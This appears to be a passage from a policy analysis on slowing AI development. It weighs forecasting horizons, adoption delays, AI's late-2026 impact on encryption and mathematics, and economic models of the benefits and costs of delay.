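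Publishing forecasts before the outcome makes them easier to check. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from three AI systems next to those of experts, along with the reasons each system gave. Readers can look for mistakes in the reasoning and later see which forecasts were more accurate. But they can't be sure that a written explanation describes how the system arrived at its number.

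### Does borrowed foresight count?

People already rely on forecasts they could not make or check themselves. A mayor who evacuates a coast before a hurricane does not understand the computer model behind the forecast, but the mayor still makes the decision, and few people would say that the computer governs the city. The mayor trusts the model because meteorologists have scored thousands of its earlier forecasts. By this standard, an AI forecast could count as human foresight if similar forecasts that looked equally far ahead have a good record.

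AI could improve planning as well as prediction. De Neufville points out that a single probability rarely helps decision makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Asking human forecasters about every alternative is slow and expensive, but a council could put hundreds of questions to an AI system in a day.

Those would be conditional questions, such as how many claims handlers will be unemployed in 2029 if the city starts retraining them now. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to believed the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

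A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Cities tend to start retraining programmes when layoffs are already coming, so a forecaster could accurately predict higher unemployment in cities that retrain, and a careless council could conclude that retraining causes it. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI distinguishes causation from correlation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

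If AI becomes good at all this, the criterion would permit faster change. An AI system that doubled the city's one-year horizon would raise the city's speed limit from a third of today's pace to two thirds. But if AI also doubled the pace of change, and the horizon shrank in proportion, the city would again have one year of warning when it needs three. To meet the criterion at twice today's pace, AI would have to make the horizon six times as long as it would otherwise be at that pace. AI progress therefore brings the city closer to meeting the criterion only if it lengthens the horizon by a larger factor than it speeds up change.

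A city that used the extra foresight from AI forecasters to change faster would also come to depend on them. If they missed a shift in the trend, the city would be changing too fast for its own economists to forecast.

Harford raises a different worry. Forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together, and a council that only receives a number misses that. Its members may be less prepared if events don't go as forecast. If they approve every plan that the system rates highly, they have little part in the choice even though they vote on it.

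People may also refuse to believe a forecast. In July, Alexander asked the two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centers. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, did not accept the numbers because he thought the question was too unusual for AI forecasters to handle well. He may be right, and if every supporter had believed the forecasts and given up, a treaty would have become even less likely. But if people ignore forecasts whenever they are unwelcome, a regulator cannot count those forecasts as human foresight.

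A cautious version of the criterion would count AI forecasts only for subjects and time spans on which independent scorers have tested them, and only if officials understand the reasoning well enough to object. Scorers have tested the best systems of 2026 over weeks or months. The city needs forecasts three years ahead, so under this rule AI forecasts would not yet allow it a faster pace of change.

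## How fast institutions have had to adapt

The imaginary city of insurers could manage without better forecasts if its insurers adopted new software slowly enough. If they took ten years to install claims software, a three-year retraining programme could start after the software went on sale and still finish in time. Some researchers think most of the economy adopts AI this slowly. If they are right, ordinary caution may satisfy the forecasting-horizon criterion without any rule.

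### Slow adoption as a speed limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products, and only invention moves at the speed of AI research.

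Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes largely from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project quotes much of this evidence in a reply.

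Slow adoption gives people time to prepare even if nobody foresaw the invention. Let *D* be the delay between the arrival of a capable model and its widespread use. If people can tell what the model will do to a job as soon as it exists, they have at least *D* of warning, and the criterion holds whenever

*D* ≥ *L*.

The city has two years to spare if its insurers take five years to install the software, but it is 18 months short if they take only 18 months.

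The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. The project also doubts that AI will always need decades of driving practice, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

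These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the share of working hours. Hours are a better guide than user counts to whether the city's claims handlers will lose their jobs, and by the end of 2025 AI still helped with only 5.7% of work tasks. But hours are a poor measure of AI's effect in AI research, where a few hundred people at one company could change what everyone else has to adapt to. *D* may therefore be long enough in most workplaces but close to zero in the most important laboratories.

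### Would anyone see trouble coming?

In a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra told Narayanan she fears that companies will use AI almost exclusively to build better AI. People outside those companies would then notice little for a few years before facing a lot of change at once. Narayanan expects the effects to spread gradually over decades, with small failures along the way that help society build defences. He thinks that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people had not measured the right things.

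Cotra and Narayanan agree about some evidence that would help settle the matter. Cotra asks Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding AI systems that lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan says this would substantially change his views, and he strongly supports giving outsiders such access. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is a start, but it measures the pace of research, not how much authority the company has handed to AI systems.

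Narayanan also accepts that foresight has limits. Nobody in the 1760s could have predicted electricity or computers, and he thinks a world of companies run entirely by AI is just as far beyond what people can usefully discuss today. This is compatible with the criterion, which doesn't require people to foresee the final outcome, and if change is gradual, they will be able to forecast further ahead as it unfolds.

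Cotra presses Narayanan on what to do if the warning comes late, for example if the first proper trial shows that AI can already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather secure the supply of materials than pause AI, but he could accept some version of a pause if the evidence were compelling and no freely available model could give the same help. His confidence that no speed limit is necessary therefore depends on testing that finds dangers early.

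### Progress that provokes resistance

Anton Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that very fast progress would slow itself down, much as a body sweats when it overheats. He describes three kinds of friction:

1. An AI company that grows very quickly has to hire people for marketing, legal work and customer support, and may lose the culture that made it inventive.
2. Customers compete with researchers for computing power, and the supply takes years to expand. If AI agents work twice as long on each task and people use them twice as much, they need four times the computing power. Even if efficiency improves threefold in the same year, demand still grows by a third.
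3. People resist sudden change. Weaving machines arrived quickly and provoked violent uprisings, while farming mechanised slowly enough for workers to move to the cities and find other jobs.

Leicht concedes that AI companies might escape these limits, for example by using AI to speed up their own research. That seems to be happening. METR's task time horizon now doubles about twice as fast as it did when *AI 2027*, the scenario he was partly answering, came out. Friction has therefore not yet slowed the growth of AI capability.

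Resistance may grow stronger once AI affects more people's jobs, but it would still be an unreliable substitute for the criterion. It usually begins after people have been hurt, and it doesn't depend on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Strikes and lawsuits might slow change in the city only to twice the pace its economists can forecast, or they might stop a harmless improvement that everyone had predicted.

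### Replacing encryption in time

AI put sudden pressure on both encryption and mathematics in the second half of 2026, which makes them informative but not typical cases. If AI outpaced only 5% of 200 institutions, a writer could still choose from ten failures, so two examples are almost no evidence of how common such failures are. The two cases can disprove the claim that slow adoption always leaves enough time, and show which part of a response takes longest.

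In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the internet. No such computer exists yet, but NIST, the American standards agency, published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years. Software, hardware and digital certificates have to support the new methods, and organisations often have to wait for their suppliers.

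The American government had aimed to convert its systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2035. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. They must change how they exchange secret keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign documents and software by the end of 2031. The order gives quantum computers as the reason and does not mention AI.

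Five months later, AI became a second reason. On 16 November, Anthropic showed outside cryptographers an attack that its AI had found on lattices, the mathematical grids behind several of the new standards. Their review group, CIRG, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later, on the day Anthropic made the attack public. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The attack matters mainly because, if NIST enlarged the lattices in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards and to build systems that let them replace any one method quickly.

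A separate discovery was more urgent. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch at once. The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

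Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to its existing timelines after Anthropic's publication. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on 3 December the NCSC confirmed that a separate discovery was new and valid. The NCSC then called for urgent action but still pointed organisations to its existing timelines.

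The institutions noticed and decided quickly. Carrying out the decision takes almost all of the steering lead time:

| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| NIST comments on Anthropic's published attack | 3 days |
| Outside cryptographers assess that attack | 14 days |
| From the June order to its deadline for exchanging keys | 4.5 years |
| From the June order to its deadline for signatures | 5.5 years |
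| From the new standards to the end of 2035 | About 11 years |
| Earlier changes of encryption | 10 to 20 years |

Cryptographers foresaw the quantum threat decades ahead, so *H* was longer than *L*, but governments used little of that time. The first standards appeared 30 years after Shor's result. The public had no warning of the weaknesses found by AI before they were announced, and the most important federal systems have four years of work left. Fortunately, officials recommend the same switch for both problems, so the plan made for the quantum threat also helps with the weaknesses found by AI, which people apparently did not foresee.

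Some of the harm is irreversible. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. Suppose an organisation needs *M* years to switch, its data must stay secret for *S* years, and a practical attack is *A* years away. The data it encrypts just before the switch is safe only if

*M* + *S* ≤ *A*.

Mosca's inequality, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca, adds the time needed to switch encryption to the time the data must stay private. If a hospital starts switching in 2026, takes four years, and must keep its records private for 25, the old encryption has to hold until 2055. The hospital would need 29 years of warning before that encryption can be broken, although the switch itself takes only four.

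Secrecy leaves everyone outside the government less time to act on the warning. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the American government has not said which encryption is weak, and that experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. A hospital will struggle to decide which systems to replace first if it doesn't know which are vulnerable. The government does have a reason to wait, because publishing the details would also help attackers.

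By 7 December, according to Soghoian, the NSA had also shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks stopping such research is unwise and will not work. CIRG, by contrast, had asked the companies to share what they had tried, including which systems resisted attack. A halt gives defenders more time only if hostile governments cannot find the same weaknesses on their own; otherwise, it mostly deprives defenders of warning.

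### Twice as many papers

Mathematicians had far less warning. In February 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer's view that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'". The blog agreed for the moment but warned that this could change quickly. It compared AI to an early-career graduate student and noted that a few months earlier, AI had not yet proved a new theorem.

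AI disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May and solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected only a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. The proof fills about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which mathematicians do not yet understand. None of these results depended on adoption by a cautious institution such as a hospital or insurer, so *D* was close to zero.

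The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, introduced new rules within one yearly cycle because they feared a flood of papers that their own authors did not understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to two similar conferences had grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had tripled. STOC usually received about 800 papers, so growth of 50% to 66% would have meant 1,200 to 1,330. The organisers allowed for up to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. With the rules in place, their public list shows 1,665 papers at STOC.

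The forecast was only slightly too low, and it came early enough to act on. Each author may now submit at most five papers, which must be public and carry the authors' real names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

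The rules did not prevent a heavy workload. If every paper gets three reviews, each of the committee's 99 members has to provide or arrange about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. But the organisers call the rules experiments and can change them next year, so a bad rule would do limited damage. The FOCS conference is moving more slowly. Its organisers discussed possible changes in November, and the *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio stays open until 4 January 2027.

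### Students who cannot wait

A doctorate in mathematics often takes five or six years, so a student who started in autumn 2025 may not finish until 2031. That student chose the subject at about the time AI was proving its first new theorems, and within a year AI could produce publishable results in an hour. Students cannot easily change careers every year, the way a conference can change its rules.

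Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, and all replied before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

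The figure shows the direction of the change but not its size. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as rigorous science. The survey records intentions, and nobody yet knows how many of these people will leave.

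The respondents' written answers suggest that they could forecast only a very short way ahead. One respondent thought it nearly impossible to predict what mathematics would look like in the next few years. Another found it equally plausible that AI would raise or lower the demand for mathematicians. A third complained that individuals kept giving opinions while nobody spoke officially for departments, journals or funding agencies.

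Some senior mathematicians had begun to propose changes before OpenAI's release. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) recommend that universities judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less by papers alone. They think mathematicians would have to change how they teach and do research even if AI progress stopped immediately. Their proposals came out on 5 October, only a day before the release, and universities would still have to adopt them.

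In September, Baker (2026) asked in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* how mathematicians would protect what needs protecting "before it gets irreversibly destroyed". A department can reverse a bad hiring rule in a year. If many students leave, however, their replacements will need five or six years to train, and there will be fewer young mathematicians to teach them.

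## Models of what slowing down would gain and cost

The pacing rules of late 2026 would give students, workers and institutions a few more months before AI reaches its most disruptive stage, according to the simulations published so far. Economists and philosophers have also modelled what people would lose by waiting. Their results differ greatly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about dangers and whose benefits count.

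### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

Amodei's proposed waiting period would stop companies from using a new AI model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might automate its own development. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic adopted, delayed it by 37. The delays are short because companies continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

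The delay is still longer than the wait itself, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the speed of AI research is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use, and without a wait it doubles every 180 days. After a 60-day wait, researchers are always using a model that is 60 days old. The growth rate *r* then satisfies

*r* = *k* × e^(−*rw*),

where *k* is the growth rate without a wait and *w* is the length of the wait. With these numbers, research speed doubles every 218 days instead of every 180. Each doubling takes 38 days longer, so after three doublings the delay has reached 114 days. A 14-day wait would add about 9 days to each doubling, or 28 days in total. The numbers are invented, but they give delays of about the same size as the simulation's.

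Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones. The table combines these estimates with Gould and Bostock's.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

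Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks gains much less. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models that are significantly more capable, so companies could use minor upgrades immediately and the real delay would probably be shorter. The estimates are also medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's estimates, because both rely on the same group's model. That group had recently underestimated progress at Anthropic.

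If the calculation above is roughly right, a 60-day wait would cut the pace of AI research to about 83% of what it would otherwise be. The imaginary city of insurers would have to cut its pace of change to 33% to meet the criterion. Even if social change slowed by the same proportion as research, the city's horizon would lengthen only from 12 months to about 14.5.

Stronger rules would gain more time. Larsen and Dean, for example, expect their cap on capability research to gain a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer such a cap to a waiting period but would ideally have both. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

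### Learning by waiting or by doing

Delaying AI by a few months could be worth a lot if people used the time to discover which uses of it are harmful. Economists disagree about whether society learns this better by waiting or by using AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may also cause harm, and assumes that society learns about the risks over time. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Companies left to themselves make poor choices about adoption because they do not pay for all the damage they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally does not fully correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that it might be best to combine a tax on machine learning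 with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose claims software would save the city $1 million if insurers installed it this year instead of next year. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which waiting a year would reveal. If insurers have already installed it, the flaw will cause damage three years from now equal to five times the software's annual savings at that point.

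If the software improves by 10% a year, the damage would be $5 million × 1.1³, or about $6.7 million, and the expected loss would be $0.67 million. Installing it now is worth the risk. If the software's productivity doubles every year, the damage would be $5 million × 2³, or $40 million, and the expected loss would be $4 million. In that case the city should wait.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) changes the assumption about learning. If regulators find out about harms only through real-world use, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger still if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of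 workers as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

In the example, the flaw might appear only when insurers process real claims. Waiting a year would then cost $1 million without revealing the flaw. But the city could find it without installing the software everywhere. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. If one insurer in 50 tried the software for a year, and its experience were typical, the city would learn about the flaw at about a fiftieth of the risk.

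Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, including learning about side effects that appear only after some time. They assume that a company cannot scale a technology back down, and that it is more willing to gamble than society because it escapes some of the harm or gains more of the benefit. They prove that a cap on the technology's scale that rises over time as evidence allows gives society the highest guaranteed payoff of any safeguard, whatever the company has learned privately.

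The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. If a company that likes risk still chooses to go slower than the cap, it has good reasons for caution, and society benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They can extend the model to include safeguards developed during the wait.

This result supports a speed limit that changes with evidence, as the forecasting-horizon criterion would require, but not the particular limit *H*/*L*. The model's cap depends on the expected benefits and harms of going further, so it could be high for a very beneficial technology even when people foresee its effects poorly.

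### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023) considers a much larger harm, human extinction, in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster, but every year of using it carries the same small risk of extinction. A planner chooses how many years to use AI to maximize total well-being. Markus' Academy (2023), summarizing a lecture by Jones, describes a first model with logarithmic utility, in which each 10% rise in income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are.

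Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Measure well-being so that a year of life today is worth 6, and let it rise with income:

well-being = 6 + ln(income compared with today).

In one model, each additional year of AI adds 0.10 to well-being but carries a 1% chance of human extinction, which is an expected loss of 1% of existing well-being. A planner should stop AI when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when well-being reaches 0.10/0.01 = 10. That takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times as rich. The chance that humanity has died out by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

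Few people would accept those odds, and the planner rejects them too after a small change to the assumptions. If the benefit of another 10% of income halves every time income doubles, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best running time in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. The tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does.

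The model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* assumes a constant yearly risk, which leaves out the main reason for slowing down, that people might make AI safer in the meantime. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses that improve safety. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced solutions that were only locally optimal. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal in some cases where it had not been in the original results, so whether the model favors a pause can depend on details that few readers would check.

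### Bostrom's case against long delays

Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues in one paper that people would die because of a delay in building it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now.

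His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the risk *x* satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or *x* < 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

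The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to two levels of initial risk.

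| Yearly reduction in the risk | Wait if the risk is 20% today | Wait if the risk is 50% today | Risk after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Risk reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it improves very fast. When waiting is worthwhile, the final risk depends only on how fast safety improves. People who start with a 50% risk should therefore stop waiting at the same level of risk as people who start with 20%.

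In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research is most productive just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study that system directly. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pause would directly limit social change because it delays full deployment, whereas Amodei's waiting period, which also falls after training, restricts only the use of a model in AI research.

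Bostrom does not claim that *Optimal timing for superintelligence* settles the policy question. In the forum discussion of the paper, he wrote that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete ethical view, though it may be part of a more plausible one. One critic feared that people would quote the results without these caveats. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

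Counting future generations nearly reverses the advice. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Bostrom's conclusion from two decades ago that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. Everyone alive today would die during such a delay, but humanity would lose only a tiny part of its future if it could last for billions of years.

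### What a year's delay has to achieve

These models make it possible to calculate how much safer a year's delay must make AI to be worth its cost. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% if people build superintelligence now. Let *p* be the risk after a year's wait, and *s* the chance that a person survives that year. Using Bostrom's 1,400 years, a person breaks even when

0.9 × 1,400 = 1 + *s* × (1 − *p*) × 1,400.

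The 1 is the year of ordinary life people get while waiting. With Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, *s* is 0.975 and *p* is 7.8%. The one-year delay must therefore cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points.

That death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 1/40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people's chance of dying is low now and rises as they age. At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With *s* at 0.9925, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

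The table shows how the answer changes with what people count as a loss. The first row assumes that a catastrophe shortens each person's life by 40 years and that each lost year is worth six years' income.

| What a year's delay costs | Required cut in a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| One year of incomes that are 10% higher | 0.04 points |
| Lives, at today's death rate | 0.6 points |
| Lives, at Bostrom's constant death rate | 2.2 points |
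| For a person with a 10% chance of dying this year | 9.9 points |
| One year of humanity's long future, at Bostrom's earlier exchange rate | 0.0000001 points |

Someone who is gravely ill benefits from waiting a year only if the delay removes almost all the danger, while a healthy 20-year-old loses hardly anything by waiting. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favor an earlier date.

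On the same scale, the 126 days gained by a 60-day wait would have to cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points at today's death rate, or 0.8 at Bostrom's. That seems modest if the risk really is 10% and researchers use the time well. If the risk is 0.1%, though, even eliminating it would not offset the lives lost. Nobody has measured how much four months of safety research reduces the risk, so the calculation gives the reduction needed but cannot show whether the extra time would achieve it.

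In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe without delaying more capable AI, but customers would get slower or more expensive service.

### If rivals keep going

The break-even calculation assumes that everybody waits. If only careful developers slow down, a careless one may get there first. Suppose a year's delay would cut a careful company's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, but a rival's system would carry a 30% risk. If the delay gives the rival a probability *q* of winning, the total risk is

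7% + *q* × 23%.

The delay makes the world less safe once *q* exceeds 13%. An international agreement removes this drawback if all sides comply, but Bostrom warns that some might secretly cheat or accuse one another of cheating.

He considers it safer for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take precautions. That pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and it needs no new authority to enforce it. But it can't last longer than the lead, which he estimates at a few months.

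Others think the United States could go slower without losing its advantage over China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China matters more than a few months of research. As AI improves, more chips mean more AI researchers running experiments in parallel and more AI workers across the economy. Parrack considers several ways this advantage could fail, including China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or American export controls breaking down.

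The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. In the example, that would lower *q*, but not to zero, and the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would far outlast America's lead. So rivalry is a weak objection to a wait of a few months but a serious one to the long delays the criterion might require.

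### Stored-up progress

A slowdown can also make later change more abrupt, as Forethought warned, because unused chips and algorithms build up in the meantime. Bostrom calls this stored capacity an overhang. When the slowdown ends, developers can use it to make several years' progress almost at once, and people will have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models.

By the forecasting-horizon criterion, a pause followed by rapid catch-up could be worse than no pause. Suppose AI would have changed a city by the same amount in each of the next four years. If a pause delays the first three years' change until the fourth, the average pace is the same, but in the fourth year the city faces four times as much change as it would have without the pause. Its forecasting horizon could then shrink from a year to three months. The three years without change help only if the city uses them to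 retrain its workers, and it may not know what to retrain them for.

wolajacy (2026) expects the opposite problem in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. On this view, AI has advanced quickly because investors keep spending more, and a pause would frighten them away. Progress would then depend only on the slow improvement of chips, and superintelligence might never arrive. Both effects could not follow in full from the same pause, because an overhang needs someone to keep paying for chips and research. A government would have to know which was more likely before choosing how to end a slowdown, and for that it would need a good forecast.

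A short waiting period should largely avoid both problems. Companies would keep training and selling models, so investors would still earn revenue and customers would still get used to each generation. A computing cap might even increase short-term benefits. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. More hospitals and schools could then use existing models, though they would wait longer for new ones.

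Bostrom points out that a pause in AI development prolongs people's exposure to risks, from existing AI and from sources such as disease and war, that more advanced AI might have reduced. If better AI would remove a 0.2% yearly risk of some other global catastrophe, each year of delay must lower the risk from AI itself by at least 0.2 percentage points to compensate. He also cites the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period when people can build doomsday technologies but aren't rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

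### Slowing only the dangerous uses

Defenders of the criterion could answer most of these objections by narrowing it. A selective rule would slow a use of AI only if its effects are hard to reverse or hard to forecast. Requiring both conditions instead of either one would change the rule considerably, so the table compares the two versions.

| Use of AI | Easy to reverse? | Well forecast? | Slow if either test fails | Slow if both tests fail |
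|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer tries claims software and keeps its staff | Yes | No | Slow | Allow |
| Doctors prescribe an AI-designed drug after full trials | No | Yes | Slow | Allow |
| A company publishes a powerful model's weights | No | No | Slow | Slow |
| A company uses a new model to design its successor | Probably not | No | Slow | Slow |

The "either" version slows all four, including the small trial that Gans would use to learn about harms, so it hardly answers the objection. The "both" version allows the trial and the drug. It also fits the economic models fairly well, because Acemoglu and Lensman find that different sectors need different rules, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in their case for a cap that nobody can scale the technology back.

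Like the original criterion, the "both" version would need capability or risk thresholds alongside it, because it allows harmful, irreversible uses if experts have forecast them accurately.

Uses of AI that are each reversible can also have an irreversible combined effect, such as leaving a city with no trained claims handlers to hire. Until the effects are clearer, a regulator could limit the share of the city's claims that software may settle. The limit would apply to the city's total, so any single insurer could still run a trial.

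Uncertainty about the rule might do more damage than the rule. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A company may decide not to develop a product if it cannot tell whether a regulator will consider the product's effects well forecast. Because a forecasting horizon is hard to measure, this could happen often unless the regulator published a list of the uses it would slow and allowed everything else.

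Such a list would probably slow ordinary medical progress only a little. If governments also sped up drug approval, as Amodei proposes, saving one year there would more than offset a 126-day delay in AI research.

Bostrom's argument still applies under the selective rule. The benefits he describes, such as an end to ageing, depend on superintelligence, and the step in the last row of the table is the one most likely to lead to it. Slowing that step would delay those benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes, and on whether people count only those who might die waiting or also everyone who could live afterwards.
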